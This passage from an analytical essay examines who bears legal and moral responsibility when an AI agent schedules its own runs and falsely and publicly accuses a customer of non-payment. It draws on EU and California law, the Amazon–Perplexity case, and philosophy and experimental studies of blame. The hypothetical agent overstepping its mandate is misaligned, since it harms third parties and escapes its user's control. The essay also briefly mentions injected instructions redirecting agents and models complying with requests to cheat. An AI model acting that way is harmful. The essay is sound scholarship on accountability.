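The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, removes some of these obstacles. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and holds the maker liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. When judging safety, a court must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after its release. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. The developer of Dana's agent therefore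 could not avoid liability by saying it had not expected run 5.

The directive also lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the developer fails to comply, the court must presume a defect. A developer would therefore have good reason to keep proper records of its timers.

Acme can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and the directive doesn't cover reputational damage. If run 5 had named Acme's buyer, and the buyer had then developed medically recognised depression, the buyer could claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude claims against volunteers who write agent software.

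The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent sold before then stays under a 1985 directive that doesn't clearly cover software, unless its maker later modifies it substantially. Member states have until the same date to write the new directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the new directive directly against a private company, and would depend on how far judges can interpret the older national law to match it.

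### What AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, neither Dana nor the developer can argue in defence under California law that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

The statute expressly keeps other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Applied to run 5, it would probably work like this:

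| Argument | Who might make it | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent set its own timer and decided to publish, so the harm isn't mine | Either | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that a request to follow up would end in a public accusation | Either | Yes |
| Acme lost those customers because a competitor cut its prices | Either | Yes |
| Dana's instruction was reckless and nobody supervised the agent | Developer | Yes |
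| The product hid its timers from me | Dana | Yes |
| The agent bears 40% of the fault, so reduce my share | Either | Almost certainly not, as the agent is neither a person nor an entity |

AB 316 therefore rules out the defence that the agent scheduled run 5 itself. But a developer who cannot argue that "the agent did it by itself" can still argue that "we could not have foreseen what the agent would do", and may use much the same evidence. Judges will have to decide when the second argument merely restates the first. A sensible approach would be to ask what kind of behaviour was foreseeable. A developer could surely foresee that an agent free to write its own next instruction would sometimes choose badly, even if it did not foresee an attack on Acme on a particular Friday.

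The statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A California Legislature analysis of the bill gives the example of a navigation system that decides to accelerate and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins if they prove that the company's design or testing was flawed, whatever the AI "decided". Acme would likewise have to prove what Dana or the developer did wrong.

Sources differ on how much AI developers had relied on the autonomy defence before AB 316 barred it. Baker Botts, a law firm, writes that some had tried it. According to the legislature's analysis, the bill bars the defence before any court has tested it, and defendants have mostly relied on other arguments, such as free speech and the federal immunity for online platforms. No court appears to have applied AB 316 so far, which fits the legislature's account.

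### Does Dana's permission bind a website?

Acme has been the only third party so far, but the operator of the website where the agent posted is another, and it may not want agents on the site at all. An appeals court has now overturned the order that an online marketplace won against the developer of an AI browser agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In March 2026 the trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It set the order aside on 4 August.

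The appeal turned on who "accesses" Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the assistant works:

1. The browser on the user's own computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The assistant carries it out in the user's browser.

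Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't be the one accessing it because the statute refers to "whoever" gains access, and the opinion calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity access Amazon.

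The appeals court did not decide whether a user's permission is enough to authorise access. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges had no need to, because they had found that Perplexity didn't access Amazon at all. The trial judge's view that a user's permission isn't enough no longer supports an order.

It is also doubtful whether the reasoning covers self-scheduled runs. Comet works through a browser on the user's machine and carries out a task the user has just set. An agent that chases an invoice for weeks is more likely to run on the developer's servers, which, unlike Perplexity's, would contact websites directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges left room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a site. Run 5 could easily involve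 both more autonomy and more direct communication.

In McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog, recalls an older case about Cablevision's remote video recorder, which stored television programmes on the company's machines. The court held that the customers made the copies because they had pressed the button. A customer could choose a programme hours before the machine recorded it, much like a user-scheduled run, so the delay didn't matter. But the customer had still chosen the programme. The argument about the button would have been much weaker if the recorder had picked programmes to suit the customer's tastes, and Dana did not press a button for run 5.

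Winning the point about access may also leave users worse off, because if the user is the one who enters the site, its owner can pursue the user. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon may still control access through its terms of service. FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the request failed on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint, filed later that month, that relies more on contract. Amazon also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, and showed Muse's users a message saying that an unauthorised agent breaks conditions they had agreed to.

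Dana can break a contract by giving the agent permission to use an account. If the website in run 5 bans agents, its operator could close Dana's account or sue for breach, and it would hardly matter to the operator whether Dana or the agent had chosen the time of the run.

### What providers' terms can and cannot do

AI companies also try to use contracts to settle responsibility in advance. Their standard terms usually make users responsible for how they use the service and limit what the company must pay. OpenAI's December 2024 terms also required businesses to reimburse OpenAI for losses from third-party claims about their use of the service. Open-source licences generally provide the software "as is" and disclaim all liability.

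These terms don't bind Acme, which never agreed to them. A contract between two people can't take away a third person's right to sue, so Acme can claim against the developer whatever Dana accepted when signing up. In the crane case, the hire agreement stated that the driver would count as the hirer's servant, but the judges still held the harbour authority liable to the man the driver had injured. The European directive forbids contract terms that limit the maker's liability to an injured person.

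The terms do affect who ultimately pays. If Acme wins against the developer, the developer can seek reimbursement from Dana, provided the terms cover the claim and are enforceable. Courts often require clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence. The developer can also recover only what Dana is able to pay, so it bears the risk that Dana goes bankrupt.

A developer might also present its terms as evidence that it warned Dana. A useful warning would need to explain that the agent will set timers for itself and might publish something, but a sentence on page nine reading "you are responsible for all actions of the agent" explains only who is meant to pay.

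### A worked division of fault

When several people have contributed to a harm, a California jury can assign each a percentage of the fault. The percentages below illustrate how a jury might divide fault for run 5 under two versions of the facts. They are not predictions, and another jury could reasonably choose very different ones.

In the first version, Dana saw every timer. When run 4 scheduled run 5, Dana's phone displayed "Acme has ignored four reminders, escalate", with three days to cancel. Dana opened the notice and did nothing. In the second version, the product created timers silently by default, and the only way to see them was a setting that Dana had never heard of. Everything else is the same, and the agent could publish without approval in both. Suppose the jury gives each failure a weight:

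| Failure | Timers shown | Timers silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana set no limits on method | 2 | 2 |
| Dana misfiled the payment | 2 | 2 |
| Dana ignored the notice about run 5 | 3 | 0 |
| The developer let the agent publish without approval | 3 | 3 |
| The developer hid the timers | 0 | 3 |
| Dana's share | 7 of 10, or 70% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Developer's share | 3 of 10, or 30% | 6 of 10, or 60% |

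The agent is assigned no share of the fault, because under AB 316 its autonomy is no defence and only people and entities can share fault. The defendants might want some fault assigned to Acme, which could have stopped everything by answering one reminder. A jury would probably give that little weight, since Acme had paid and didn't owe anyone an explanation.

Suppose Acme's loss is $20,000, made up of $15,000 in lost orders and $5,000 for the damage to its reputation. In California, Acme can generally collect the whole of its economic loss from either defendant, but each owes only its own share of the damage to reputation. This matters if Dana has no money:

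| | Timers shown | Timers silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana's share of the loss | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| Developer's share of the loss | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| What the developer owes Acme if Dana cannot pay | $15,000 + 30% of $5,000 = $16,500 | $15,000 + 60% of $5,000 = $18,000 |

Showing the timers cuts the developer's share from $12,000 to $6,000, but if Dana is insolvent, it saves the developer only $1,500. A developer whose customers are mostly small businesses therefore gains more from preventing accusations than from being able to prove it sent a notice.

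The three points for ignoring the notice assume that it was easy to understand and that Dana received few like it. If it had been one of 200 that week, most of them about polite reminders, a jury might give Dana only one point for ignoring it and the developer two more for an unusable warning system. The shares would then be 50% each. If Dana had deliberately switched the notices off, the jury might blame Dana about as much as for reading and ignoring the notice.

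A court may also have to divide the developer's share, because one company often trains the model and another builds the software around it. The missing approval step and the silent timers are faults in the software. The model's maker would more likely be liable for the model's tendency to turn "escalate" into a public attack, if Acme could show that better training or testing would have prevented it.

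Finally, the terms of service could change who pays. If Dana had agreed to reimburse the developer for all such claims, and a court enforced the agreement, Dana would end up paying the full $20,000 even if the product hid its timers.

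## Does the agent's own choice take blame away from people?

Owing money and deserving blame are separate matters, since a contract that leaves Dana paying for Acme's whole loss doesn't make Dana's behaviour any worse. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself, but a moral version of that argument deserves an answer. Nobody told the agent to accuse Acme, so perhaps its choice to do so makes Dana or the developer less to blame.

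### Does run 5 break the causal chain?

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic defence of this kind of argument in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that a later free and deliberate act generally breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. Honoré's 2005 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same name gives the example of someone who wrongly blocks a path, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path caused the injury, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, we would naturally say that the passer-by caused it.

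Honoré justifies the rule by arguing that people need some outcomes to be distinctively theirs. Without the rule, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible.

Run 5 was deliberate in the limited sense that the model chose a public accusation as a way to get the invoice paid. But the model had already decided to escalate in run 4, and it chose how in run 5, starting from a note that contained the instruction to escalate. If run 5 began in a fresh session, the model may never have weighed publication against what Dana originally wrote. A person who plans an attack on Tuesday and carries it out on Friday has three days to reconsider, but the agent was inactive for those three days.

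The agent also had its facts wrong when it acted. In Hart and Honoré's account, someone who doesn't know the relevant facts isn't acting fully voluntarily. If a poisoner hands a nurse a syringe of poison labelled as medicine, the nurse's injection doesn't break the causal chain between the poisoner and the harm. Dana didn't mean to deceive the agent, but Dana's misfiled payment is a large part of why it made the error. The model's choice made the accusation public, but the accusation was false mainly because of Dana's filing. So even if the model's choice excused Dana for the publicity, it wouldn't excuse Dana for the mistake.

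Breaking the causal chain also doesn't end responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people can be responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm, even when we wouldn't say they caused it. If a decorator leaves a client's front door unlocked and a thief steals the silver, the client can fairly blame the decorator, because the point of locking the door is to keep thieves out. Similarly, people limit an agent because it might go too far.

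Some critics of Hart and Honoré object that the best explanation of a harm needn't identify who should answer for it. That seems right here. "The model chose to publish" explains well why Acme got an accusation instead of a fifth reminder, but it doesn't identify who should have prevented the accusation.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes a different argument, based on control. He observes that we usually hold the operator of a machine responsible if it works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important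 meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them, and calls this a responsibility gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies a similar argument to war. An autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

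- The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could choose wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer ordered the weapon into battle but didn't choose its target.
- The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

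Sparrow thinks someone must be answerable for deaths in war, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to current AI agents. The developer can't predict what the agent will do, and neither can the user, since the agent may depart from the user's prompt because of an error or because a third party has slipped instructions into what it reads.

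Sparrow argues that the more an autonomous weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it out. He considers the objection that the officer chose to use the weapon and accepted the risk. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and the same might be true here. Sparrow answers that artillery is merely imprecise, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its target.

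In Dana's case the reply is stronger than Sparrow allows, because blame for carelessness only requires someone to foresee the kind of harm. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but is still at fault for letting a dangerous dog loose. The developer of an agent that can publish without approval is in a similar position. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for Dana and the developer.

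Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest filling the gap by agreement. A person of high enough rank could accept what they call "blank check" responsibility, agreeing in advance to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do, even with no other causal connection to it. The person would get the prestige of the office in exchange, and their informed consent would make the arrangement fair.

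Dana's general consent looks like a blank cheque of this kind, but Dana probably didn't know it was one. Someone who types "follow up as needed" wants a bill paid and hasn't agreed to answer for anything the software might do. The developer would be a better party to accept that responsibility, since it knows what the product can do and earns money from every customer. Knowingly accepting responsibility in advance can oblige someone to explain the harm and put it right, but it doesn't mean they were careless.

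Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. The software's maker, the model's maker and Dana have no such hierarchy, but each had some control. Dana controlled the instruction and the files, the software's maker controlled whether a scheduled run could publish, and the model's maker controlled the training. Looking for one person who controlled everything makes the responsibility gap seem larger than it is.

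In a few cases, perhaps nobody would be to blame, as with many accidents. Suppose Dana had allowed only emails and the developer had tested the product thoroughly, but the agent reached a public page through a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Dana and the developer would still have to take the post down and tell Acme what had happened.

### Tracking, tracing and the nearest human

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

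Run 5 fails the tracking condition because the agent responded to Dana's wish for payment but not to the reasons against attacking a customer who might have paid. It probably also fails the tracing condition. Dana understood the invoice but not what the agent might do, and the developer's engineers, who understood the agent, had never heard of Acme. This diagnosis is useful because it shows what people should have done before the run. The developer could have told Dana what the agent could do, or built it to ask before taking a new kind of step.

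A company can easily satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a responsible person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger the "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complicated automated system, the nearest human may likewise absorb the blame, protecting the system's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

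*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who program with AI agents, describes users who remained responsible for code that they hadn't written or closely followed and that sometimes went beyond what they knew. The study concludes that leaving final approval to users isn't enough to make their responsibility meaningful. Dana would be in the same position if the developer treated a click on run 4's note to escalate as approval of a public accusation.

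Self-scheduled runs can make this worse. The operators in Elish's account are at least present when the system fails, but Dana may be asleep when the timer goes off and, without a notice, may not know that the agent set it.

### Can the agent itself be blameworthy?

If the agent deserves some of the blame, there may be no gap to fill. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) make perhaps the best recent case that an AI system can deserve blame, in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They avoid Sparrow's problem about punishment by defending a more modest kind of blame, in which we judge an agent badly for what it did and disapprove of it.

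This kind of blame is fitting when an action expresses ill will or a lack of good will. If Babila steps on your foot because she wants to hurt you, her action reveals something bad about her, which it wouldn't if somebody had pushed her. Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, sees a man lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. He has nothing against the man, but his indifference makes him blameworthy. Using a theory on which good will consists in having the right desires, Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can show the same indifference.

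They also think blaming an AI system can be useful. Blame lets people protest, show which norms they hold, and start a conversation with others about what went wrong, even if the system doesn't feel guilty.

Even on this theory, it is unclear whether the agent in run 5 was blameworthy. If it pursued payment with no regard for Acme, it resembled Travis. If it gave weight to Acme's interests but wrongly believed that Acme was refusing to pay, its fault was closer to bad judgment. To tell which it was, we would need to know whether the model has anything that works like a desire, and we can't establish that from the text of the accusation.

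Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could meet such conditions. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that the main capacities of a moral agent, including action and responsiveness to moral reasons, don't require consciousness, which would remove one obstacle. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent that can author its actions and bear commitments, and that models of the current type can do neither. We can judge their outputs by moral standards, as we can judge a forged signature, without the outputs being anyone's commitments.

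If the agent were blameworthy, Dana and the developer would be little less to blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be shared out. If a taxi company hires Travis knowing what he is like, his guilt doesn't make the company any less guilty. An opinion article in the magazine Undark (2026) also argues that an agent can simulate regret but can't bear a sanction or repair the damage, and that treating it as a moral person tempts people to shift their own accountability onto it. Acme would still need someone to correct the record, whether or not the agent was to blame.

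### How observers divide the blame

People often treat blame as a fixed amount, though philosophers may say it isn't one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money. In one study, which varied how much the user had decided, about 160 people rated the user's blame and the AI's on separate scales from 0 to 100.

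| Who decided what | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user set the goal and told the AI to hack | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the means, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a vague instruction. The first user ordered a crime and the second asked for something innocent, so participants may have blamed the second less because that user had better intentions, not because the instruction was less specific. The user's blame hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. Participants seem to have held the user partly responsible for starting such a system, whatever it then decided.

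Another study swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human for money and the human chose to hack. Blame averaged about 94 for the human and about 26 for the AI that had set the goal. When a human set the goal, that person's blame averaged nearly 50. This is roughly what Hart and Honoré would predict if a human's free choice breaks the causal chain more completely than a machine's. But participants may simply blame an AI less than a person for giving the same instruction.

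People's judgments also changed for reasons that should make us wary of relying on them. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, this description lowered the user's blame rating from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user had done nothing different. Dana could likewise look less guilty because someone described the agent as a model, a scheduler and a publishing tool. Mentioning a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's ratings, while the AI's stayed much the same.

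Jurors can't assign fault to an AI system in court, so those who blame one have to assign that fault to someone else. To study who receives it, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The participants then learned that an AI can't legally bear fault and divided the fault again.

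Suppose a juror had first given Dana 40%, the developer 40% and the agent 20%. The agent's share could then move in several ways:

| Second verdict | Dana | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer takes the agent's whole share | 40% | 60% |
| The juror keeps the other two in proportion | 50% | 50% |
| Dana takes the agent's whole share | 60% | 40% |

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the user or the victim. That figure includes jurors who only raised everyone else's share in proportion. The user or the victim received more than a proportional share in 26 of the 95 judgments where Nguyen and colleagues could make the comparison (27%). Not every shift was a mistake, since it isn't obvious that the deployer should always take all of the AI's share, but the jurors had learned nothing new about what the user or the victim had done. This looks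 like an example of Elish's crumple zone, and the person who takes the blame can even be the one who was harmed.

### Does saying less make Dana less responsible?

If observers blame people less for vague instructions, people can use vagueness to get something done without taking the blame. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people do this. Participants reported ten private die rolls and earned as many cents for each roll as the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

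| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a first study of 597 people and a second study of 801, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by saying that people feel less bad about cheating when they don't have to ask for it explicitly. Someone who writes "if I roll a one, report a six" has to admit to cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the cheating to the machine. The measure was strict because it counted any of the six settings short of full accuracy as at least partly dishonest, but the pattern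 also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls.

It is less clear that a typed instruction has the same effect. About a quarter of the 390 people who wrote instructions in ordinary language said they had asked for cheating, similar to the share in the group that set explicit rules. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation improved behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

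The bigger difference was in how the agents carried out the instructions. About half of the human agents refused a request to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying, while the machines overwhelmingly complied. Specific prohibitions reduced the machines' cheating, and the models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, so newer systems may do better. But someone who gives software a vague order still has less reason to leave limits unstated than a business owner who can usually count on a bookkeeper's conscience to rule some things out.

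Nothing suggests that Dana wanted an accusation and avoided asking for one. People are also vague because they are busy, because they trust the product, or because they have no idea what it can do. These reasons matter morally, so the same words can deserve very different amounts of blame:

| What Dana typed | What Dana knew | What Dana would be to blame for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Publicly accuse Acme of not paying" | The agent would publish it | Ordering a damaging accusation without checking the files properly |
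| "Get the money, I don't want to know how" | The agent might attack Acme publicly | Nearly as much, since Dana accepted that risk and avoided finding out |
| "Follow up as needed" | The agent could publish things | Carelessness in setting no limit, and the misfiled payment |
| "Follow up as needed" | Nothing suggested it could do more than send email | Little beyond the misfiled payment |
| "Email Acme only" | The agent was supposed to obey | The misfiled payment |

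Whether saying less makes Dana less responsible depends on what Dana might have said instead. Dana is less to blame than someone who ordered the accusation, because the agent chose to make it, but more to blame than someone who typed "email only", because Dana left open a choice that a few words would have ruled out. The agent's decision doesn't remove that additional blame.

A vague instruction can add to the developer's blame without reducing Dana's. The developer built a product that treats three or four words as enough for weeks of unsupervised work, when it could have had the agent ask what "as needed" covers. Because the work is spread over many runs, Dana's original instruction matters less over time if Dana could see the reminders getting harsher and said nothing. The user behind MJ Rathbun also had chances to say more whenever the agent reported back.
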